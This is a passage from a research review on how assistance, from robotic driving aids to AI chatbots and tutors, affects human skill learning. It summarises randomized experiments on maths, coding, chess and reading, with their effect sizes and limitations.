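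The estimates of φ were also less tailored to each learner than the theory suggests. In LunarLander, the program updated them every 30 attempts as the learner improved. In the driving studies, the researchers calculated them beforehand from other novices and kept them fixed. The parking estimates came from 272 attempts by 17 people. Task reward was constant in that study, so φ alone determined where the program guided people to begin parking. It probably guided most of them to a similar place, whatever their individual difficulties.

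For racing, the researchers used a linear model based on 50 novice drives. If everything else stays the same, a linear model's estimate can only rise or only fall as speed increases, so it can't represent a moderate speed as the most instructive. Yet the zone of proximal development is supposed to be a middle range between too easy and too hard.

A more basic problem is that φ measures how much help improves performance, which may differ from how much the learner would gain from practice. The difference could be largest in hopelessly hard situations. Srivastava and colleagues expect φ to be low there, but that is true only if the helper fails too. A strong helper may succeed where a novice has no chance, and φ will then be very large.

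For comparison, Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, choose practice tasks for computer programs by multiplying the learner's current chance of success by the gap between that chance and the best achievable one. They prove that, for a simple kind of learner, choosing tasks this way gives the fastest expected progress. A program that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, so a hopeless task scores close to zero.

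The table applies both measures to three invented situations, with success under strong help standing in for the best achievable chance.

| Situation | Success alone | Success with strong help | Gap | Gap × success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Within reach | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Hopeless | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The gap alone gives the hopeless situation the highest learnability score, while the product gives the highest score to the one within reach. If φ were 0.88, Proximal State Nudging would also cut the weight on the expert's action from 0.8 to about 0.10, so the learner would reach a corner she almost never gets round with most of the help gone.

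A weak helper avoids this problem. If it raised the chance of success in the hopeless situation only from 0.02 to 0.05, the gap would be 0.03, as small as in the easy situation. In LunarLander, where the helper was weak, situations far off to one side got very low scores. The driving studies estimated φ with an α of 0.8, so the LunarLander result is only weak evidence that they avoided the problem.

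Some evidence suggests that the problem was not severe in practice. Collisions stayed low in the racing study, which would be surprising if the program had often guided people into corners they couldn't manage. In the Z-COACH study, strong help produced rankings closer to the coach's than weak help did. But the coach was choosing among three broad skills, and his ranking reflected his judgement about what to teach, not what people learned. A direct test would give people equal help while they practised in situations with high and low φ, then compare how much their unassisted driving improved.

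## Experiments that take the AI assistant away

Researchers can test an AI assistant in much the same way as a driving aid, by randomly choosing who practises with it and then testing everyone without it. The robot experiments measured people's effort closely but often didn't test what they could do later. Experiments with AI assistants tend to include the later test, but researchers can't measure mental effort directly, so they have to infer it from what people type, skip or get wrong.

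### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, it took place in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

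The classes differed only in what students could use during the practice period. Some classes practised with their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model that would usually give the solution when asked. A third set had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, but the researchers told it to give hints without giving away the full solution. Teachers also supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

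The table shows scores out of 100, adjusted for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers and graders.

| | Notes and textbook | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems, help available | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam, no help | 32 | 27 | 32 |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than without a chatbot, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, which had never had a chatbot. That is a loss of 5.4 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group, with a plausible range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2, so its improvement in practice led to little or no improvement on the exam.

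Bastani and colleagues found no sign that GPT Base harmed students by teaching them wrong methods. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it the students' most common question, "What is the answer?" If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done worst on exam problems that resembled the ones it often got wrong in this test, but the researchers found no such pattern.

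The researchers think students used the chatbot as a "crutch". Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors, although students at this level should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. This suggests that many of them were copying. The students' messages also suggest this, since those with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor increasingly asked for help or tried their own answers.

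Unlike GPT Base, though, GPT Tutor both withheld full solutions and had the teachers' solutions and advice, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. A third chatbot with the teachers' material and permission to reveal the answer would have separated the two. Practice scores also counted towards students' final grades, which gave students a good reason to ask for answers. They might use the same chatbot differently if only the exam counted.

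The students misjudged how the chatbots had affected their learning. Those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam scores. A school that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the harm from GPT Base and credited GPT Tutor with a benefit that the exam did not confirm.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions and reading

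In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for three trials of about 15 minutes each. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, either alone or with GPT-5 in a panel beside the problem. The assistant had the correct solution to every problem, and people could get it by typing "answer?", so bad answers are an unlikely explanation for the assistant's effects. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. They had told the AI group that it would be unavailable for some problems, but not when.

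People could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, so Liu and colleagues use skipping as their measure of persistence. (It was also the quickest way to finish and get paid, although that was true for both groups.)

The second trial repeated the first with 11 practice problems and a short test beforehand. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test, with five for practice and three for the final test.

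| Final test, no help | People analysed | Solved: AI group and control group | Skipped: AI group and control group | Standardized difference in solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% | −0.42 |

The AI group solved fewer problems in all three trials. About half of each gap came from skipping more problems and the rest from getting more wrong. In the first trial, for example, the AI group's solve rate was 17 percentage points lower, with 9 points due to extra skipping and 8 to extra wrong answers.

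The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying the assistant's answers. This check and an attention test removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group probably ended up with fewer weak performers.

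Liu and colleagues ran the second trial largely to fix this problem. They excluded people based on the unaided test at the start, and the two groups then lost similar shares of people. The gap in solving shrank to 6 points but remained significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

So lower performance is better established than lower persistence. The clearest evidence on persistence now comes from the reading trial, which had 168 people and only three final questions. The researchers counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that quickly.

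### Lost practice or a passing contrast

If people did worse because they had missed practice, they should still be behind the next day, whereas the effect could be gone within the hour if the cause was that working alone felt slow after instant answers.

Missed practice probably explains some of the gap. The control group had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems alone, and the screen showed them the correct solution after each mistake. One of the three test problems exactly repeated a practice problem. The control group had already tried it themselves, while many in the AI group had presumably asked the AI for the answer.

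Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in persistence. One is that when an assistant finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take less time, so working alone feels harder. This would make them more likely to use the assistant next time, which would shift their expectations further. The other, mentioned earlier, is that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do.

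A rival explanation is that people react briefly to losing the tool and then recover. flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI*, a blog post about the study, interprets the result as a withdrawal effect and compares it to extinction, which in psychology means the weakening of a behaviour once its reward stops.

This is close to the researchers' first explanation, because a changed sense of how long a task should take is itself a kind of contrast. Liu and colleagues compare it to the way people get used to pleasures. But people who took only ten minutes to get used to instant answers might get used to working alone again just as quickly. The main disagreement is over whether the change builds up with repeated use, and the trials can't settle that because each lasted a single session.

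The second trial partly tested the effect of removal. The control group also had a side panel that disappeared before the final test, but it contained only three worked solutions they had already seen. Losing it was therefore a much smaller change than losing an assistant that could answer everything.

In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers, and they solved 65% of the problems on the final test. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used it solved 89%. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, even though they had also lost the assistant. This is some evidence that the lower scores of those who asked for answers were not simply a reaction to losing it.

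But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who used it differently may also have differed in other ways. Those who ignored it worked alone, much as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the problems and the control group solved 77%. Much of that difference probably comes from the kind of person who ignores a free assistant. The short test at the start found no significant differences between the groups, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed real differences. The kind of person may also explain some of the difference between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

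A longer final test would help, because three problems are too few to show whether the AI group recovers. If that group skipped many of the first few problems and then caught up with the control group, that would suggest a passing contrast. A second test the next day would be better still, since Schmidt and Bjork recommended waiting until temporary effects have worn off.

Even if the effect lasts, these trials don't show deskilling. Adults who learned fractions at school are unlikely to have lost the skill in ten minutes. They may have been less warmed up than the control group, or less willing to try.

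### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new for their work. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who used Python every week but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Half the participants had an assistant that could see their code and write the correct version on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The researchers had told them to expect a quiz but also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

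The AI group scored 50% on the quiz and the other group scored 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The quiz had 14 questions, according to the developer news site DevClass (2026), so the gap is roughly two or three questions. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because people who supervise AI-written code need to notice when it is wrong.

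The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not significant. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. On this task, developers with AI learned somewhat less on average, without clearly saving time. The result might differ for routine work, where people already know what to ask for and can recognise a good answer.

Anthropic suggests that the group without AI learned more about debugging because it made more errors and had to fix them. However, the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to the assistant.

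The number 17 appears in the results of all these experiments, but it doesn't always measure the same thing. Shen and Tamkin found a gap of 17 percentage points, as did Liu and colleagues in their first trial. Bastani and colleagues' 17% is a proportion of the control group's score, and the gap was only about 5 points. In standard deviations, the losses were about 0.7 for the developers, 0.2 to 0.45 for the online participants and 0.2 for the school students. The developers' figure is the largest but also the least precise, because it comes from the smallest experiment.

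The random assignment supports only the conclusion that having access to this assistant lowered quiz scores on average. Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the developers in the AI group by how they had used the assistant, which the developers had chosen themselves.

| Style of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code written, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
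| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on the assistant to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, and the 12 in the bottom three about 33%. Some of this difference may come from the people rather than from how they used the assistant. The developers who relied on it to fix errors were also the slowest, which suggests that they were struggling. A person who doesn't understand a library is likely to ask for more fixes and also to do badly on a quiz about it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the styles caused the difference in scores.

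The top group's average was also close to the 67% averaged by the developers who had no AI. So even if the style does matter, the table suggests only that asking for explanations avoids a loss, not that it produces better learning than working alone. Only the two people in the first row did much better than the group without AI, and that is too few to support any advice.

To find out whether explanations protect learning, researchers would have to randomly assign how people use the assistant, for example by giving some people one that explains but doesn't write code.

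### Experiments that found gains

These losses are only part of the evidence. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published an updated review of experiments on AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. The collection also includes surveys, descriptions and reviews, so most of the other papers were not experiments that fell short. But the standard was demanding even for experiments. Among the papers added in the update, 201 had a randomized or similar design, and the reviewers accepted 32 papers.

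The 52 papers include Bastani and colleagues' experiment but not the trials by Liu and colleagues or by Shen and Tamkin. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI tends to help learning more when it explains unfamiliar material than when it does the student's work, but that neither use reliably improves learning.

The best evidence of a gain comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Under supervision, undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. The AI group then scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken alone, and the gain was still there a week later. The quality of the essays changed little. Walker and colleagues report that the study had 211 students and that the comparison group used traditional resources.

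The review also describes other gains. In an experiment by Heldreth and colleagues, 58 American high-school students studied neuroscience with either a digital textbook or an AI platform that adapted the text and added quizzes and feedback. The AI group did better both immediately and three to seven days later. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 worked in pairs with a Google tutoring system in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching. Both programmes changed several things at once, including the quizzes in the first and the teachers' prompts and class discussions in the second, so the AI may not account for all of the improvement.

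Other experiments found no clear effect on learning. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations while middle-school students practised mathematics on a computer. The experiment was one of the largest in the review, with nearly 7,000 students in 20 schools. The tutor slowed practice, reduced the number of questions students completed, and didn't improve their overall score on a delayed test. In a semester-long course in discrete mathematics, early access to AI feedback and a chatbot raised homework scores but had no significant effect on exams taken without either.

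The studies may disagree partly because their students needed different things. The Turkish students had just had a lesson on their topic and mainly needed to practise, and GPT Base let them avoid practising. Contractor and Reyes's students knew little about their topic and needed information, which a chatbot can supply quickly and in plain words. Similarly, the experiments on physical guidance found that it helped most when it gave people information they didn't have.

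This explanation also fits a finding from Contractor and Reyes's experiment. Walker and colleagues report that the gains lasted better among students who used AI mainly for explanations than among those who used it mainly to draft the essay. But the students again chose how to use it, so this is only a hint. The experiments also differed in age group, subject, AI model and kind of test, any of which could explain some of the disagreement.

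### How long the losses last

The three experiments that began this section tested people almost immediately. The Turkish students took each exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, and it covered that day's problems, so the results don't show what they still knew at the end of the semester. The online participants moved straight from practice to the final test, and the developers took their quiz within minutes. These tests measure unassisted performance fairly, because both groups worked without help, but they don't measure retention.

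A few studies waited longer to test people. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students did a programming task with AI and 26 did it without. The AI group scored 89% on the task and the other group scored 69%. On a quiz about the content immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the other group scored 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Because the gap persisted, a brief reaction to losing the tool probably doesn't explain it. However, the quiz partly tested recall of lines of code, and forgetting a program's details is less serious than being unable to write one.

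Gardella and colleagues waited about a week. Walker and colleagues describe how 22 programmers worked with either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or a human partner, and later repeated the tasks alone. Copilot improved their work while they had it but not on the retest, and performance fell more after Copilot than after human help. Comparing AI with a human helper is useful because a colleague can also do too much of the work. But with 22 people, this experiment gives only a rough idea of the difference.

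In an experiment by Barcaui, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation on AI with either ChatGPT or traditional resources, then took a surprise test 45 days later, the longest delay in the review's tables of results. The ChatGPT group scored lower. Students had no reason to revise for a surprise test, so it is a good measure of what they remembered.

The ChatGPT group also reported spending much less time preparing, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Less study may therefore explain the lower scores, even if ChatGPT also affected the students' thinking. A student who used some of the 2.6 saved hours to revise might have caught up, so the loss may be avoidable, though most people probably won't use the time that way.

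| Experiment | Delay before the last test | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Same session | Worse |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | Minutes | Worse |
| Programming students with ChatGPT | 2 days | Worse, by the same margin as at first |
| Heldreth and colleagues | 3 to 7 days | Better |
| Contractor and Reyes | 1 week | Better |
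| Gardella and colleagues, compared with a human partner | About 1 week | No gain, and a larger fall from assisted performance |
| Barcaui | 45 days | Worse |

Both losses and gains can last for days, and in one experiment a loss was measurable after six weeks. The delay doesn't seem to determine whether AI helps or harms. The results fit better with whether people used the assistant to learn the material or to get the work done, although this comparison is between different experiments. Walker and colleagues say the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI can produce long-term gains.

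Studies that follow people for longer tend to lack a randomized comparison. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it uses the ordinary records of a mathematics platform. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) mentions a four-week study in which people discussed claims with an AI. Their judgements improved during the discussions, but their accuracy on new claims without the AI fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the fall could have come from harder claims, boredom or something else unrelated to the AI.

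*Verification Learning Theory* proposes a much stricter test, in which people judge new claims on topics they haven't practised, months later and without the assistant. This would measure both retention and transfer, but it would be hard to run well because most participants would keep using AI in the meantime. Researchers would have to record that use in both groups, or they could mistake the effect of several months of AI use at home for that of a few hours in the experiment.

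## Experiments that change how and when AI help is given

The experiments in the last section mostly compared having an AI assistant with not having one. Many people will have one anyway, so designers need to know which features of its help affect what people learn. Several recent experiments have varied who decides when help arrives, what people give up to request it, what information they see about their own use, and what they have to do before they get an answer.

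### What tutoring research had already found

Researchers faced this problem with computer tutors long before language models. In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven called it the "assistance dilemma": students can succeed or fail without learning, depending on whether a tutor helps too much or too little. *StudentSim*, a 2026 paper on training language models to imitate students, places direct correction at one end of the dilemma and treats it as the right choice when a student is stuck or keeps failing.

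One long-standing approach is contingent tutoring, in which the tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. This is close to assist-as-needed, although it grew out of studies of human tutors. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes several programs that worked this way. One, called QUADRATIC, lowered its hint level after a correct move and raised it when the student asked again. Others faded worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out. These programs left more and more steps for the student to fill in, and put a worked step back if the student's answers got worse.

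Contingent help has not always been better. In one study that Hou, Lee and colleagues cite, highly contingent support improved achievement only when help was infrequent. Studies have more consistently found that learners need less guidance as they learn more about a subject. In the pinball experiment with the wrist robot, guidance likewise seemed to suit the less skilled players.

Tutoring researchers also distinguish two ways of asking for help. In instrumental help-seeking, students ask for just enough help to continue on their own, such as how to find a common denominator. In executive help-seeking, they ask the tutor to do the problem or the next step. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) notes that executive help gets the task done but is associated with poorer learning afterwards. Weaker students may ask for more executive help, so the help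 may not fully explain the poorer learning.

Ordinary chatbots rarely withhold help. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that when students used a general-purpose model for coursework, over 95% of its replies explained or solved the problem, and hints were rare. With such a chatbot, students have to limit the help themselves.

### Who decides when help comes

The best test of whether students can do this comes from chess. For *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani recruited 216 chess club members to train at home for 12 weeks against a chess program matched to their level. The players had all trained for at least a year and could earn bonuses of up to $150, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*.

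*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes how the platform helped players. At important points in a game, the program alerted every player that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After the player moved, it either confirmed the choice or showed and explained the move they had missed. The researchers randomly gave some players an extra button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

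Players with a button for on-demand AI help improved by 30% and players without it by 64%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The button helped during training games, but the other group gradually caught up even in those games. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the skill gap remained weeks after training ended. Few experiments on AI help have covered both months of practice and a later test.

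Players pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the last. They knew this was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When the researchers asked which kind of training they would pick in future, 40% of the button group chose no tips, more than chose any other option.

That choice makes sense if an available answer is a burden even to someone who resists it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) concludes from a mathematical model of self-control that AI help can leave people worse off even when they don't use it, because turning it down takes effort. But in the same model, AI can also increase the skill people acquire under some conditions.

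However, the button changed more than who decided when help came. It gave players more help and showed them the answer before they had tried to find it, whereas the alerts made them choose a move first. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made training less rewarding. Any of these differences could have reduced learning. To isolate the effect of choice, the researchers would have needed a third group that saw the same number of revealed moves at times set by the program. The ski-simulator experiment made this kind of comparison, and the people who chose when to have the poles did better.

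The chess experiment is good evidence against an unlimited answer button during practice, and weaker evidence against giving learners any control. The button group still improved, and both groups gained more than club members who never used the platform, though the researchers had not assigned those members at random.

The researchers traced the loss to requests for help in positions that were hard for the player but manageable. Requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This fits the idea behind Proximal State Nudging, that learners gain most from situations they can just manage. But players chose when to press the button, so this finding is less certain than the overall gap between the groups. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less, while stronger players lost about as much as weaker ones.

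People may also ask for feedback at the wrong times. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* (Riedl and Bogert) studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. The players were much more likely to seek AI feedback after a success than after a failure, although feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse. The study was observational, so other differences between situations could explain some of these results.

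### When a delay did not help

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found no sign that making students work alone first was better than giving them unlimited AI help, though they had expected it to be. They gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. Some had only the text, some also had an AI tutor throughout, and some got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. Everyone then took a test with neither text nor tutor.

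Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 higher, which was not significant. The difference between the two tutor groups was just short of significance (p = 0.066), so constant access may not be better than delayed access. But the results do not suggest that the delay helped.

The students with constant access read for nearly six minutes on average before their first question, and asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared. Fischer and colleagues think the wait left them with confusions they could have cleared up on the spot. The tutor became available after a set time, so a confused student had to wait just as long as one who was reading comfortably.

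The two experiments offered different kinds of help. The chess button gave players the move they were supposed to find. The economics tutor could explain the chapter, but students had no test questions to give it and still had to understand its answers. The experiments also differed in length. Chess players took weeks to reach 11 requests a game, and the economics experiment's 25 minutes were too short for a habit like that to develop.

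Some students may manage free access better than others. The tutor's benefit was clearest among those who said they rarely procrastinated and didn't mind being bored. Fischer and colleagues treat these comparisons as suggestive because each one split an already modest sample.

### What a request costs

Another way to limit help is to charge for it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, using puzzles in which people put six objects in order from five clues. The 124 participants solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, practiced for 20 minutes, and then had another short phase alone.

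During practice, one group had no help. The other two could press a button that revealed the correct place of one object, chosen at random. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and each request cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Even at the higher price, a person could buy a whole solution for at most 0.9 points and still make a profit, because knowing the places of five different objects reveals the place of the sixth.

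| | No help | Help at 0.18 points | Help at 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests during practice | None | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain from first to last phase, in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Average time per puzzle in the last phase | 92 seconds | 87 seconds | 112 seconds |

People with cheaper help asked for it twice as often and improved least, but the evidence for both results is weak because they passed only a lenient one-sided test at the 10% level. The evidence for a difference in speed is stronger. In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had received cheaper help was significantly slower than either of the others.

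Wu and colleagues also found that practice scores overestimated how well people who asked for help would do alone, and slightly underestimated how well the others would do.

### What the latent-ability model can show

To look more closely at what people did during practice, the researchers used a latent-ability model. "Latent" means that ability is not observed directly. The model infers it from accuracy and speed, which are both imperfect signs of it:

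accuracy = average accuracy + ability + noise

log of time taken = average log time − ability + noise

Each person has one ability before practice and another after it. The model explains the change between them as

change in ability = a + b × starting ability + c × solo share + noise

Solo share is the fraction of a person's total time on a puzzle that passes before they first ask for help. Someone who works for 60 seconds, asks for help and finishes 20 seconds later has a solo share of 0.75 on that puzzle. Someone who never asks has a solo share of 1.

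The estimate of c was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246. One more minute of working alone during the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, they found no association with improvement. Solo share was also slightly better than the number of requests at predicting results for people left out of the calculation.

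The model therefore supports the claim that, among people who started with similar ability, those who thought for longer before asking tended to improve more. It can't show that the thinking caused the improvement, because the researchers assigned the price of help at random but participants decided for themselves how long to work before paying it. Someone who learns the puzzles quickly has less need to ask early, so fast learning could produce a high solo share.

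The measure also has weaknesses. It counts a minute of staring blankly at the screen the same as a minute of reasoning. The model also assumes that greater ability improves both accuracy and speed, but the randomly assigned groups differed only in speed. Making people wait a randomly chosen time before they could ask for help would be a better test of whether early independent work matters.

### Showing people how they use the assistant

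The chess players knew in a general way that they were relying on help too much. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether pointing this out after every problem helps. They call this metacognitive feedback, meaning information that helps people track their own thinking.

In one experiment, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones alone. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. The assistant explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only to people who explicitly asked for it.

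People in the feedback groups saw a short message after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice on the next problem. A chart showed who had done the work, on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message did not tell people how much help to use.

The researchers also tried rewarding people for using less help, with points that had no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

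| | Practice problems solved | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 78% | 10% | 64% |

The main analysis combined the two groups that saw feedback and compared them with the two AI groups that didn't. On average, the feedback groups solved about 66% of the test problems and the others about 60%. The difference was significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.03), though the 95% interval just included no effect. The effect on requests for complete answers was similarly borderline, so these results are promising but need to be replicated.

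Feedback brought people back to roughly the level of those who had practised without AI, but not clearly above it. The AI-only group did slightly worse than the no-AI group, but the difference was not significant, a milder result than Liu and colleagues found with similar problems. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the complete answer made people less likely to take it. Fewer than 40% of their AI-only group ever asked for it, whereas most of the AI group in Liu and colleagues' second trial had mainly asked for answers. The explanation is reasonable, but the new experiment did not test it because no group had an assistant that volunteered answers.

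Feedback seems to have worked by breaking up runs of requests. About the same proportion of people asked for at least one complete answer with or without feedback. But after asking for one, people asked again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback, compared with 70% without it.

The reason is less clear. People who saw the feedback were no better at predicting their test scores or telling which of their answers were right. They may simply have felt watched or a little embarrassed by the chart. If so, the effect could wear off as people get used to the messages, and a single session with an immediate test can't rule that out.

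The reward had no detectable benefit. People in the reward group asked for help on fewer problems, but 63% of those problems involved a complete answer, compared with 51% in the feedback group. They lost no points for asking for guidance, but may have avoided the assistant altogether to be safe. They also reported more mental effort than the feedback group. Penalizing help may thus reduce useful help along with harmful help, although money might have had a different effect from points.

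### Hints before answers

Many AI tutors offer hints instead of the answer. Bastani and colleagues tested one in Turkey that avoided the harm an ordinary chatbot caused, but it didn't clearly improve exam scores. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suspected that students need a reason to use hints properly, so in their large experiment in Tennessee schools, mentioned in the last section, they varied a second feature along with the AI tutor (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026).

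Some students were under a mastery rule, which required them to get three questions in a row right before moving on. A student who copied an answer would still have to solve the next question. Students with the AI tutor could ask for help with the first step, and the tutor would offer a choice between a correct step and a common mistake. They then had to attempt two more questions before asking again. If they got a question wrong, the tutor led them through it in stages. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution after a mistake, so the study compared the tutor with another reasonable form of help.

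On the first exercise, the mastery rule raised the proportion of students who got three correct answers in a row by 29 percentage points, but it made no difference to their test scores a week later. A short run of correct answers was therefore a poor sign of lasting skill. This is a problem for fading systems that withdraw help after a few successes, because they rely on the same sign.

Under the mastery rule, students with the AI tutor were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, though they took longer to answer it. A week later, they scored about 3 percentage points higher than students without the tutor on a question like those in the first exercise. This gain was only marginally significant and was the most favourable of several comparisons. It was also small, but practising the exercise at all raised scores by only about 4 points. On a comparable question about a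 topic they had not practised, the two groups scored about the same.

A smaller study found a much larger difference, but its evidence is weaker. In an undergraduate statistics course, *Beyond Access* (2026) compared students who used a guided language model, an unrestricted one or none. Guided use brought no consistent advantage while students were practicing. On a later quiz without help, the guided group scored 23 points higher than the group that used no model, though the true difference could plausibly be from 5 to 39 points. The researchers grouped students by what they actually did, so the guided group may already have been more diligent.

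### A language model that fades its help

Hou, Lee and colleagues built a programming tutor, CoMeT, that raises and lowers its help during a conversation. It divides a task into the decisions that matter, such as whether a program should add a surcharge before or after a discount. For each decision, it has a ladder of help:

- It asks about the decision and points to where the learner can find the answer.
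- It asks again with a specific hint.
- It offers a contrasting case to think about.
- After a fixed number of attempts, it gives the answer to that one decision and moves on.

If the learner doesn't use the help, the tutor moves up one level of help. As soon as the learner does, the tutor returns to the lowest level. It withdraws help more abruptly than the treadmill robot, which kept 40% of its force from one step to the next. Learners can also slack, because one who keeps asking without thinking will eventually get the answer, much as the hand robot HWARD moved the hand of a patient who did nothing.

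The researchers had 131 adults write three Python programs, each with a different tutor. One tutor did whatever the learner asked, one only asked questions, and the third was CoMeT. CoMeT required as much thinking from learners as the question-only tutor did, by the researchers' measures, and frustrated them less. It gave away the full answer in one session in 16. The question-only tutor was never supposed to give away the answer but did in one session in six, so telling a language model to withhold answers is evidently not enough.

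Deciding when CoMeT should reduce its help was difficult. A human tutor can wait for a correct reply, but learners often ignored CoMeT's question and changed their program or wrote about something else. The researchers examined 515 occasions on which CoMeT had reduced its help and concluded that this was safe when the learner's message addressed the decision in question, even if the message was not very thoughtful.

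The experiment compared mental demands, workload, delegation and frustration, but did not test what people could do later without a tutor. It shows that a language model can fade its help in a way people tolerate, but not whether they learn more. One reason for caution is an earlier study, described by Hou, Lee and colleagues, in which students scored higher on a programming task with either a full assistant or one barred from writing code, but learned no more than students who had no AI.

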